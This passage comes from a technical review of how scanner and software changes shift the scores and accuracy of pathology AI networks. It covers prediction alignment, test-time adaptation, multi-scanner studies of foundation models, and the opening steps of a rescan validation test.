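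The update also worsens the scores' calibration. Before it, a slide with a score of 1 had a 20% chance of containing cancer. Afterwards, a slide with that score has a 55% chance, because it would have scored 1.8 under the old software. A pathologist who had learned to treat scores near 1 as doubtful would now underestimate the risk.

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUC stayed largely similar across five scanners, while the predicted probabilities shifted between scanners.

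### When diseased and disease-free slides become harder to tell apart

Now suppose the update lowers only the cancer scores by 0.8, as in the example of the lost nuclear texture. Sensitivity again falls to 58%, but specificity stays at 84%, so the laboratory misses more cancers without getting fewer false positives. AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.80.

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.2 would bring sensitivity back to 84%, but specificity would then be 58%, and false alarms would rise from 127 to 337. If every score had simply fallen by the same amount, the same new threshold would have restored the original results completely.

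*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports a fall in AUC for a network trained on Leica scans to recognise how a laboratory had preserved the tissue. AUC was 0.94 on test slides from the same hospital, 0.88 on slides from another Leica scanner model, and 0.72 at two hospitals with scanners from Philips and 3DHISTECH. The researchers attribute the drop to the scanners, but the hospitals also differed, so tissue preparation may have contributed.

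A laboratory cannot distinguish the two failures using a fall in sensitivity alone. It also needs the specificity or the AUC, and measuring either requires slides with known diagnoses.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

Roschewitz and colleagues developed Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), a method to correct a score shift without any new diagnoses. It leaves the network unchanged and converts each new score into the score that the same kind of slide would have received before the shift.

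The method needs two collections of scores. The reference set comes from the images on which the developers chose the threshold, and the alignment set comes from recent images made under the new conditions. UPA then takes three steps:

1. For both sets, compute the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores at or below each value.
2. Match each new score to the reference score with the same share below it, and connect the matched points with straight lines.
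3. Apply this conversion to every later score from the changed scanner, and compare the result with the old threshold.

In symbols, the converted score is

$$T(s) = F_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\mathrm{new}}(s)\bigr),$$

where $F_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the two cumulative distributions. Image editors use the same technique, histogram matching, to give two pictures the same range of brightness.

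In the example of the pure score shift, the conversion looks like this:

| New score | Share of new scores below it | Reference score with the same share below it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 40.5% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70.5% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 88.2% | 2 |

UPA calculates that 0.8 should be added to every score. This correction returns sensitivity and specificity to 84% and the share of slides called positive to 29.5%. The method doesn't require labels showing which slides contain cancer, but it does assume that the new set has about the same proportion of slides with cancer as the old one.

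A laboratory could get the same classifications by moving the threshold from 1 to 0.2. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to convert the scores because this also keeps their meaning. In their breast cancer task, the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on the shifted scores and 0.14 after alignment.

If the laboratory has labels, it can move the threshold without assuming constant prevalence. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes this approach for images of the retina. The researchers used 10% of each new dataset (48 to 102 images) to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the hypothetical pathology laboratory, a sample of 50 slides would contain only about 10 cancers, so each missed cancer would lower the measured sensitivity by about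 10 percentage points.

### Tests on lymph nodes and mammograms

For pathology, Roschewitz and colleagues used Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. They then used another 33,560 patches from the same three hospitals to set the threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity. The other two hospitals supplied 34,904 and 85,054 patches for testing. Half of the patches in each set contained cancer.

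The network's AUC held up well at both new hospitals, but the old threshold no longer gave equal sensitivity and specificity. The researchers fitted UPA with 5,000 unlabelled patches from each new hospital and 5,000 from the reference set, then tested it on 15,000 other patches. They repeated this 500 times with different random samples. UPA largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals.

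UPA did not make the network more accurate, however. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, went from 0.868 to 0.864 at one hospital and from 0.859 to 0.863 at the other. Since half of the patches contained cancer, the network classified about 93% of them correctly both before and after alignment. UPA changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. That matters to a laboratory that needs a certain sensitivity, but the benefit is more modest than the recovery in the worked example. The experiment also compared hospitals with different staining, so it provides little evidence of how large a shift a scanner update causes.

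In the mammography tests, the benefit of UPA depended heavily on the size of the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on 12,285 screening cases from the United Kingdom and set its threshold on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner. They tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers, with roughly 4,000 cases each. UPA raised the Youden index from 0.295 to 0.651 on an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary. On the Siemens and GE scanners the index fell by 0.005 and 0.004, though UPA improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity there too.

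The simulated software update also used mammograms, all from the Hologic scanner. In each of 250 runs, 250 cases arrived per week, and the researchers sharpened every image from a certain week onwards. UPA quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity that the sharpening had upset. The researchers did not run the simulation on pathology slides.

UPA refitted its conversion each week with the cases from the previous two weeks. In the worked example, this schedule would leave sensitivity at 58% in the first week after the update, because the conversion would still be based only on old scores. Sensitivity would rise to about 71% in the second week, when half of the scores would be new, and return to 84% in the third. A laboratory that knew the date of the update could avoid mixing old and new scores by starting a fresh alignment set that day.

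### How many slides alignment needs

In the mammography tests, an alignment set of 250 cases was enough to correct the shift, and Roschewitz and colleagues got stable, near-optimal results with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. Each case had four images. Developers can reuse the cases they chose the threshold with as reference cases, so only the new cases require extra work, and they don't need labels.

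A rough calculation gives similar numbers for the hypothetical pathology laboratory. Even if the true proportion of cancer stays the same, a random sample of slides contains somewhat more or fewer high scores than expected, and UPA corrects for the difference as if it were part of the shift. With 250 slides, sensitivity after correction would be between 78% and 89% in 95% of samples, instead of exactly 84%. With 50 slides, the range would be 68% to 94%. Both ranges assume a perfectly known reference distribution.

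The pathology experiment used 5,000 patches, but these could have come from only a few slides. A single whole-slide image can yield thousands of patches, all from the same patient and with the same stain. Five thousand patches from three slides would poorly represent the laboratory's other patients.

UPA also needs a separate conversion for each scanner. If a laboratory updates one of its two scanners, a single conversion fitted to their pooled scores would overcorrect scores from the unchanged scanner and undercorrect those from the updated one. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore fit a conversion to each scanner independently, which also helps when one scanner is out of service and the other takes over its slides.

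### Where alignment fails

The conversion doesn't change the order of the slides, so AUC stays the same. In the loss-of-separation example, UPA would restore the share called positive to 29.5%, but many of those slides would be false positives. Sensitivity would rise from 58% to 65% and specificity would fall from 84% to 79%, leaving both well below their original 84%. The score distribution would look normal again, which could make the remaining loss of separation harder to notice.

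Like other corrections for acquisition shift, UPA fails when prevalence changes. Suppose the scanner stays the same but the proportion of slides with cancer rises from 20% to 40%. The network still works correctly and now classifies 43% of slides as positive. UPA treats the extra high scores as a shift and lowers them until only 29.5% of slides are positive. In 1,000 slides, 400 of them with cancer, the network would detect 337 of the cancers without UPA but only 262 with it.

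The table gives the result for this and other changes in the hypothetical laboratory. Each cell shows sensitivity first and then specificity.

| Change | Without UPA | With UPA |
|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 0.8 | 58%, 96% | 84%, 84% |
| Only cancer scores fall by 0.8 | 58%, 84% | 65%, 79% |
| Cancer rises from 20% to 40% of slides | 84%, 84% | 66%, 95% |
| Cancer falls from 20% to 5% of slides | 84%, 84% | 91%, 74% |
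| All scores fall by 0.8 and cancer rises to 40% | 58%, 96% | 66%, 95% |

UPA still helps in the last row, but it recovers less than a third of the lost sensitivity because the change in patients masks most of the change in the images.

If the laboratory knows the new prevalence, it can adjust the reference set to match. For 40% cancer, it could keep all 200 reference scores from cancer slides and randomly choose 300 of the 800 from disease-free slides. UPA would then give the right conversion. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend this resampling and advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They argue that constant prevalence is a reasonable assumption in screening programmes. That assumption is less safe in a hospital laboratory, where a new clinic or a change in referrals can alter the mix of slides within weeks.

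Label-shift methods, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), assume that only the prevalence has changed and estimate its new value from unlabelled predictions. This assumption is false after a scanner update, which changes the images, so the methods can estimate a different prevalence even when the patient population is the same.

If an update lowered every score by 0.4, the hypothetical network would call 21% of slides positive. It would call the same share positive if there were no update but cancer prevalence fell from 20% to 7.5%. The laboratory should correct the scores only in the first case, but it cannot distinguish the two cases by the share called positive. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain the result of the larger shift of 0.8, because the resulting 14.5% is below the 15.9% that the network would call positive without the update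 even if no slide contained cancer.

The full distribution of scores holds more information than this one number, but it does not always reveal the cause. In a related case, *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) found that when one collection's labelling standard omitted a subtype, the methods tested could not detect the omission from the predictions, and the correction had to come from the collection's documentation. For a scanner, the equivalent documentation would be the update's date and a record of where the slides came from.

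Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes. Medical device rules also help determine whether a laboratory may let the correction run automatically.

### Adapting the network itself

UPA works only on the final scores, whereas test-time adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to adjust the network or its decision rule during use. In principle this could repair a loss of separation, since it can change how the slides are ranked, but it can also make the ranking worse.

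One of the simplest methods adjusts batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. The method replaces the average from training, which the network would ordinarily use, with the average from the new images. If an update lowers a feature by 0.4 everywhere, the average falls by 0.4 too and the change cancels out. But the average also moves when the new images contain more cancer, so the method, like UPA, is vulnerable to changes in prevalence.

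Other methods train the network further without labels. Tent, the best known, minimises entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Tent adjusts a network's normalisation layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions. For a predicted tumour probability $p$, entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so reducing it makes predictions more confident. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually right. If a scanner update lowers the predicted probability for a tumour patch from 0.6 to 0.4, Tent tends to push it further towards 0, which makes the error more confident.

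Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can fail on Camelyon17 in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network on patches from one hospital, adapted it to unlabelled patches from another, and tested it on held-out patches. About half of the patches at each hospital contained tumour.

| New hospital | True tumour share | Called tumour before adaptation | Called tumour after adaptation |
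|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Adaptation corrected most of the error at hospital 4, but at hospital 5, where the correction was needed most, the network ended up calling every patch normal. Nielen and colleagues attribute this collapse to the change of hospital, which had shifted the features of more than half of the tumour patches across the decision boundary into the normal group. Entropy minimisation then tightened this mixed group and drew in the remaining tumour patches, and the bias grew with each step.

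Their remedy gives more weight to patches in the less common predicted class. With two classes, each patch is weighted in proportion to $1/(2P)$, where $P$ is the share of patches with the same prediction. For hospital 5, a patch predicted normal would start with a weight of 0.59 and a patch predicted tumour with 3.33. The weighting prevented collapse in every pair of hospitals they tested. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the weighting.

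This is a large improvement, and unlike UPA's result on Camelyon17, it reflects fewer errors overall. But the method starts by assuming that the classes are equally common, which is true of Camelyon17's patches but not of most routine work. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the predicted shares may get worse when the class proportions change. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that earlier adaptation methods may depend on: the classes are balanced, all new images have the same type of shift, and the images arrive in batches. A single scanner update would usually meet the last two, so unequal classes are likely to be the main obstacle in a pathology laboratory.

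*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a broader comparison. It tested sixteen adaptation methods and an unadapted baseline on Camelyon17 and a set of colorectal images, using five kinds of network and 2,958 runs in total. Averaged over all runs, no method raised AUC by more than 0.001, and the batch-normalisation method lowered it by 0.016. T3A, which rebuilds the final classification step from confident predictions, lowered AUC by 0.134 and raised the expected calibration error by 0.199.

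The averages may hide gains on some networks and losses on others. AUC also does not depend on the threshold, so Tent's average change of +0.001 need not contradict the collapses that Nielen and colleagues observed. The reason to use these methods was to avoid the need for labels, but a laboratory could not count on a benefit from any of them without testing it on labelled slides.

Some of the failures were also hard to detect. In 54 runs, AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. T3A and another method, LAME, accounted for 51 of these runs. Both leave the network's feature layers unchanged, so the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the result stayed the same, and a pathologist would not have noticed the problem by checking them.

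A more cautious approach corrects the features without changing the foundation model. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other regions of the same slide as controls. For each control, the method finds similar regions in a stored set of images from the original scanner and measures how far the control's features lie from theirs. A formula learned from paired rescans uses the typical difference to estimate the scanner's effect on the region of interest, and the method subtracts this estimate from the region's features. Once the formula is trained, the method needs only the current scan of each slide.

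Hou and Huang tested the method on 48 slides from five scanners, with two foundation models. It reduced the average distance between a region's features on the new scanner and on the original one by 16% to 39%. When they left the new scanner out of training, which is closest to an update after which nobody has rescanned any slides, the distance fell by 26% for one model and 16% for the other. Most of the improvement remained when the controls came from other slides on the same scanner, so the method mainly learned a correction for the scanner as a whole.

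Smaller distances do not guarantee better diagnoses, because the correction could remove some biological information along with the scanner's effect. Hou and Huang planned to check this on prostate biopsies, but at most six patients met their requirements for training, fewer than the minimum of ten they had set.

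## What happens to accuracy when the same slides are scanned differently

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the open web found no first-hand report of a real scanner update, on site or remote, that made a trained pathology network less accurate. Such a loss may still have occurred without being reported, because few laboratories use these networks routinely, and one that noticed a loss might tell the manufacturer but never publish. The available evidence is a few accounts of related failures and a larger number of experiments with several scanners.

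### Failures in working laboratories

The closest case involves a stain. In *Horror Stories in Pathology Informatics* (2026), a College of American Pathologists podcast about real events with identifying details changed, two pathologists discuss a ten-month-old boy who came to hospital after three days of intermittent fever. His blood count showed no neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and too many eosinophils, another type of white blood cell. Doctors gave him intravenous antibiotics, admitted him to the children's cancer ward and scheduled a bone marrow biopsy, but his count was normal the next morning.

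The laboratory's analyser photographs blood cells on a slide and sorts them with AI. Neutrophils have purple granules and eosinophils have bright red ones. After the stain's formula changed, the software classified neutrophils as eosinophils. It now got about 40% of the cells wrong instead of an occasional one. A technologist noticed the mistake but left to handle an urgent test, then came back and released the count without correcting it. The staff had approved the new stain by looking at the slides, without checking whether the software still sorted the cells as before. A laboratory that approved a scanner update only by eye could miss a failure in the same way.

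CAP Today describes another case, from Duke University. Laura Barisoni trained a network to find glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in frozen sections of donor kidneys. The training images came from one Aperio scanner, but the frozen section laboratory used a different Aperio scanner. Her colleague Dr Jeck had expected the many artefacts of frozen tissue to matter far more than the scanner, but he says he was wrong and the algorithm's performance "took a big hit". He gives no figures, and the change involved a different machine, not just different software. However, both scanners were the same brand, so using a single manufacturer did not prevent the drop in performance.

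A scanner's images can also change without a software update. For *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, researchers scanned the same prostate slides on several machines and ran quality-control software on the images. One scanner's images were out of focus, and its technicians confirmed a faulty part and maintenance problems. If a network's scores changed in the week of an update, a laboratory would have to rule out such a fault before blaming the new software.

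None of these accounts includes accuracy before and after the change. Those figures are available for the real breast ultrasound software update described earlier and for the simulated update in which Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened mammograms. For pathology, the figures come from comparing scanners.

### Detecting dividing cells

An early experiment, reported in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), found very large losses in accuracy. It tested a network that finds dividing cells, which pathologists count when they grade breast cancer. The images came from 200 patients at one Dutch medical centre, 50 patients for each of four scanners. Experts had marked the dividing cells in the images from three of the scanners. Aubreville trained a standard object detector on one scanner at a time, repeated each training run five times, and tested every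 detector on ten held-out images per scanner.

The table gives the average F1. The last row is for detectors trained on TUPAC16, an older collection of breast cancer images from two sources.

| Training images | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
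| TUPAC16 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

F1 averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and about half that when they came from different scanners. The average for different scanners is 0.325 in the abstract but 0.359 in the paper's text, which matches the average of the values in the table.

The drop in accuracy depended on the direction of the switch between scanners. Detectors trained on the Hamamatsu XR reached only 0.14 on the Aperio, while detectors trained on the Aperio reached 0.39 on the Hamamatsu XR. The 0.14 has a standard deviation of 0.13 over the five training runs, so some of these detectors performed much better than others by chance, even though they were all trained on the same images.

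Aubreville also tested whether a laboratory could predict the loss without any labels. He trained a second network to recognise, from the detector's last layer of features, which scanner an image came from. If its average error is $\varepsilon$, the distance between two scanners is

$$\text{distance} = 1 - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is 0 when the second network can only guess and 1 when it is always right. The average distance was 0.82, so the error was about 9%. The detectors' features clearly carried the scanner's signature, but the distance had almost no relation to F1, with a correlation of 0.039. For detectors trained on the Hamamatsu XR, for example, the other Hamamatsu scanner was the nearest by this measure, at 0.57, and F1 there was still only 0.19. Detectors trained on the Aperio did much better on that same scanner, at 0.43, despite a distance of 0.93. A small distance after an update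 would therefore be poor reassurance.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the scanner alone. Each scanner's images came from different patients, and ten test images is a small sample. F1 also depends on the threshold, so the experiment cannot show whether the model's scores had only shifted or no longer separated dividing cells from other cells.

### Rescanning prostate biopsies

In *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020) kept the patients the same by rescanning the same glass slides. They used 582 slides from several centres, all scanned on a Philips machine, to develop a network that detects prostate cancer. Its AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation on these slides. They then tested it on two outside collections scanned on other machines, rescanned both collections on the Philips machine,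 and tested it again.

They also tried two ways of correcting the original images by computer. One adjusted the stain colours to match the development slides. The other used a cycle-GAN, a set of networks that learns to redraw images in the style of another collection, including its sharpness.

| Images | AUC, first collection (85 slides) | AUC, second collection (50 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.92 | 0.83 |
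| Rescanned on the Philips machine | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Original scans, colours adjusted | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Original scans, redrawn by cycle-GAN | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Rescanning recovered about a third of the gap to 0.98 in the second collection and none of it in the first. If the scanner had caused most of the loss, rescanning on the training scanner should have removed most of it, so staining and tissue preparation probably mattered more. The cycle-GAN's results support this, because it could correct stain differences that rescanning leaves in place. Its advantage over plain colour adjustment suggests that sharpness or texture also mattered.

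However, the collections were small, with only about 18 and 26 cancer slides, judging by the reported accuracies. At the threshold that caught every cancer, rescanning lowered specificity from 64% to 42% in the first collection but raised it from 33% to 53% in the second. The lowest-scoring cancer slide alone determines this threshold, so one difficult slide can cause a change that large.

The researchers chose new thresholds for each version of the images, so their results describe how well the network ranked the slides, not how it would have performed at its old threshold.

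### Fourteen foundation models on five scanners

Thiringer and colleagues found that AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, largely held across scanners while the predicted probabilities shifted. They scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from a Stockholm hospital on five machines: two Grundium models, a Philips, and two Hamamatsu machines of the same model. Thirteen pathology models and one network trained on ordinary photographs converted the images into features. Small classifiers then used these features to predict the tumour's grade and whether it carried each of three markers that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2. The researchers had trained these classifiers ten times for each model and task on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection.

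When predicting grade, most models had consistently lower AUCs on images from one of the Grundium scanners, which has a maximum magnification of 20×. Other differences in AUC were small relative to their uncertainty.

The individual classifications changed more. Thiringer and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, treating each scanner as a rater. A value of 1 means that every slide gets the same classification whichever scanner is used. The values ranged from about 0.4, for the model Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

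About 9% of the Stockholm tumours were HER2-positive. Suppose a network called 9% of slides positive on each scanner, with a kappa of 0.4, the lower value, between scanners. Two scanners would then agree on 90% of all slides, but a slide called positive on one would have only a 45% chance of being called positive on the other. With a kappa of 0.85, the chance would be 86%.

The researchers plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its predicted probability on another. For most pairs of scanners, the points departed systematically from the diagonal. If the model's probabilities for the same slides are consistently higher on one scanner, they cannot be well calibrated on both. The plots do not measure calibration directly, however, because they do not compare predictions with the true frequency of disease.

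CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained partly on images with captions, were the most consistent models across scanners overall. In one test, the researchers took a slide's features from one scanner and looked for the nearest match among the features from another. Between the 20× Grundium and the Philips scanner, the nearest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% with Phikon-v2. H0-mini, a small model derived from the much larger H-Optimus-0, was also more consistent than H-Optimus-0, although its probabilities still shifted between scanners. Newer or larger models were not reliably more consistent than older or smaller ones.

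More stable models were not necessarily more accurate. The UNI and H-Optimus models had particularly high AUCs, but neither family was among the most stable. Stability alone can also be misleading. The network trained on ordinary photographs produced features for a given slide that varied less between scanners than those of most other models, but only because it gave all slides similar features, and it was among the worst at prediction. Thiringer and colleagues concluded that none of the 14 models was robust enough. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also found scanner bias in foundation models, using slides from several scanners.

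### Sarcomas and a different ranking of models

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, reached a different conclusion about which models hold up. The researchers scanned eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3DHISTECH machines. They trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three on 280 other slides, all from an Aperio scanner.

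TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate whichever scanner supplied the training images. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and an ordinary convolutional network lost accuracy when those images came from the Hamamatsu or 3DHISTECH scanner. In Stockholm, however, CONCH-v1.5 was among the steadiest models.

The two experiments used somewhat different tasks and measures. The sarcoma classifier had only eight training slides per diagnosis and chose between 14 diagnoses, while the breast classifiers had hundreds of training slides from many hospitals and chose between two or three classes. The sarcoma study counted correct diagnoses and did not report whether the probabilities shifted, so TITAN and UNI-v2 may have kept their accuracy while giving different scores. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its own classifier will withstand an update just because it uses a foundation model that ranked well in a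 published study.

UNI-v2 also illustrates how a network can record which scanner was used without relying on that information. In a two-dimensional plot of its features, the images of each diagnosis split into three groups, one per scanner. The diagnoses remained well separated, which may be why the classifier still worked. TITAN's features, which describe a whole slide rather than a single patch, showed hardly any grouping by scanner.

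### Networks that changed little

Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, report one of the most robust results. They trained a network to outline tumours, using 20,270 images of colorectal, endometrial, lung and prostate cancer from 4,305 patients, scanned on two different machines. They compared its outlines with hand-drawn ones using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that both marked, divided by the sum of the two marked areas.

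On a group of colorectal cancers scanned on five machines, the average Dice coefficient ranged only from 82.9% on the Aperio GT 450 DX to 84.6% on the older Aperio AT2. The AT2's small lead is unsurprising because it also supplied training images. In other tumours, switching between the AT2 and a Hamamatsu scanner changed the average by less than 0.6 percentage points for colorectal, endometrial and lung cancers, and by less than 1.4 points for breast cancers, which were absent from the training set.

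These differences are small compared with the disagreement between pathologists. When two pathologists outlined the same 304 breast tumours, their outlines had a Dice coefficient of 77%. One of them repeated the task about two years later, and the new outlines scored 91% against the earlier ones. The network scored 88% against that pathologist.

Skrede and colleagues calculated Dice from the outlines produced after the network's scores were thresholded. A large shift in the scores would have moved the outlines and lowered Dice, so both the decisions and the ranking remained stable here. The average could still hide changes on individual slides. The network also had a serious weakness unrelated to scanners. It marked no tumour in 108 of 332 images of small bladder tumour fragments, although every image contained some.

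A study of Hirschsprung's disease found that a tool trained on much less data was similarly robust. Children with this disease lack ganglion cells, a type of nerve cell, in part of the bowel, and a pathologist may have to search dozens of slides before concluding that the cells are absent. In *Algorithm-assisted diagnosis of Hirschsprung’s disease*, Greenberg, Samueli and colleagues (2024) tested a system that searches the slides, scores each possible ganglion cell from 0 to 1, and shows the pathologist the best candidates in sets of three images.

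The developers had built the system with slides from one hospital, scanned on a Philips scanner. On that scanner, the pathologist and the system together recognised 39 of 40 cases with ganglion cells. On slides from the same hospital, they recognised 30 of 30 with a Hamamatsu scanner and 21 of 22 with a 3DHISTECH scanner. A few cases on each scanner needed a second opinion from an expert. The researchers had neither adapted the system to the new scanners nor corrected the images.

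Greenberg and colleagues counted a false alarm when the system scored an image set above 0.7 but the pathologist was certain it contained no ganglion cells. They counted a miss when the system scored a set below 0.3 but the pathologist was certain it did contain them. They also tested slides from three other hospitals, all scanned on the Philips scanner.

| Source of the slides | Scanner | False alarms | Misses |
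|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | Philips | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Training hospital | Hamamatsu | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Training hospital | 3DHISTECH | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Hospital A | Philips | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Hospital B | Philips | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Hospital C | Philips | 0.6% | 5.4% |

The 3DHISTECH scanner more than doubled the rate of false alarms, and slides from other hospitals produced many more misses. Misses are worse in this task because a pathologist can quickly dismiss a false alarm. In that sense, the change of laboratory did more harm than the change of scanner, even though the system's training had included two cases from each of the other hospitals.

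These errors did not change the diagnoses, partly because the system shows many candidates per case and the pathologist has to recognise ganglion cells in only two sets to rule out the disease. One missed cell therefore rarely matters, but a network that classified each slide without a pathologist would lack this safeguard. The error counts are also lenient, since they exclude any score that moved to between 0.3 and 0.7 and any cell that the system never proposed.

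### Why some losses are large and others small

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. A dividing cell differs from its neighbours in the fine shape of its chromosomes, which a little blur can hide. A tumour is a large region, and Skrede and colleagues shrink each image to 1 micron per pixel before the network processes it. Each pixel then averages about 16 pixels of a typical 40× scan, which removes most differences in sharpness. The tumour's outline also depends on thousands of cells, so mistakes about a few of them barely change its area.

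The effect can vary even within one slide. In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) aligned scans from different machines to within a micron and compared, patch by patch, a network's predictions of how breast tumours will respond to treatment. The variation in predictions between scanners correlated strongly with the density of the tissue in the patch. An average over whole slides could therefore hide a large change in one kind of tissue.

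Training on more varied images seems to help. In Aubreville's experiment, training on the two-source TUPAC16 collection gave an average F1 of 0.52 on the three scanners, compared with 0.36 for training on a single different scanner. The sarcoma researchers found a similar benefit for staining. When they added 121 slides from other hospitals to 835 from their own, four of the seven models classified outside slides significantly better. In both comparisons, the training sets also differed in size or in their patients, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Thiringer and colleagues found that even very large and varied collections had not made most foundation models robust.

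Many of the largest reported losses come from comparisons in which staining or tissue preparation also differed. For example, the tissue-preservation network in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* was 89% accurate at its home hospital but 56% and 50% accurate at two other hospitals, which used Philips and 3DHISTECH scanners.

The sarcoma study suggests that staining differences alone can lower accuracy substantially. It compared slides from the home laboratory with slides stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on Aperio machines. Average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses fell from 93% to 87% for TITAN, from 91% to 74% for CONCH-v1.5 and from 82% to 47% for the ordinary convolutional network. The two groups contained different cases, so harder tumours may explain some of the drop. But the scanner affected colour more than the staining did.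 When 30 hospitals stained sections from the same tumours and the researchers scanned them all on three machines, the measured stain colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by hospital.

Results can also appear to disagree because they use different measures. The network for tissue preservation had an AUC of 0.72 at both hospitals with the poorest results, so its scores still contained some information. If the two classes were equally common and the scores followed normal distributions like those of the hypothetical laboratory, an AUC of 0.72 would allow about 66% accuracy at the best threshold. At the hospital with the 3DHISTECH scanner, the network's accuracy was 50% and its F1 was 0.66. A network that called every slide positive would get almost the same figures in a balanced collection. The scores of the two classes probably overlapped more than before and had also shifted past the threshold,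 and a new threshold would have corrected only the shift.

### From a new scanner to a new software version

Results from the two Hamamatsu machines in Stockholm suggest that a typical update may have much less effect than a new scanner model. For all 14 models, matching features between the two machines almost always identified the same slide. The predicted probabilities were also nearly identical in the examples that Thiringer and colleagues plotted. Only Virchow's features differed visibly between the machines. Of these experiments, this comparison is the closest to scanning a slide twice on one unchanged scanner. Repeat scans on a single machine would be the proper baseline, because focus and alignment vary slightly from scan to scan, and an update matters only if it changes the scores by more than this variation does.

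However, two machines of the same model have separate lamps, lenses and sensors but probably run much the same software, whereas a software update changes the processing on the same hardware. The close match in Stockholm therefore indicates that small differences in hardware did little harm. It does not show how a new sharpening step or tone curve would affect accuracy.

For the *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023), researchers scanned the same slides of dog skin tumours on several machines and trained networks to outline the tissue. Networks trained on images from a 3DHISTECH scanner, the P1000, did much worse on other scanners. Its images had similar overall statistics to those from an Aperio scanner, yet networks trained on the Aperio images transferred quite differently. The researchers suspect that the manufacturer's own image processing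 was mainly responsible, but they did not test this by switching it off. If they are right, a change in software alone could reduce accuracy as much as a change of scanner, and comparing average colour and brightness might not reveal the problem.

3DHISTECH scanners also had the most false alarms in the Hirschsprung's study and the widest spread of colours in the sarcoma study. Either a shared style of processing or the optics could explain this pattern. Janowczyk and colleagues accept a limited check for an upgrade within one scanner model, and the Duke laboratory's experience with two Aperio scanners is a further reason not to skip it.

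Scanner comparisons can also understate the risk, because researchers prepare the images carefully before testing a network. Thiringer and colleagues, for instance, converted all images to the same number of microns per pixel, so their experiment could not measure the effect of an update that recorded a wrong pixel size.

The same researchers left out a common step that discards blurry patches before analysis, because for some slides it removed quite different numbers of patches depending on the scanner, and they wanted to study the foundation models alone. A hospital's system may well include such a filter. If an update made images slightly blurrier, the filter could discard patches it used to keep, some of them containing tumour, and the network would never score them.

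## Testing an update before patients' slides depend on it

A laboratory can test how an update will affect its network by doing a paired rescan, which means scanning the same glass slides under the old and new software and running the unchanged network on both sets of images. A difference in the network's outputs larger than ordinary scan-to-scan variation almost certainly comes from the update.

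The test has six steps:

1. Decide in writing how much the scores and the calls (the positive or negative results) may change.
2. Choose slides with known diagnoses.
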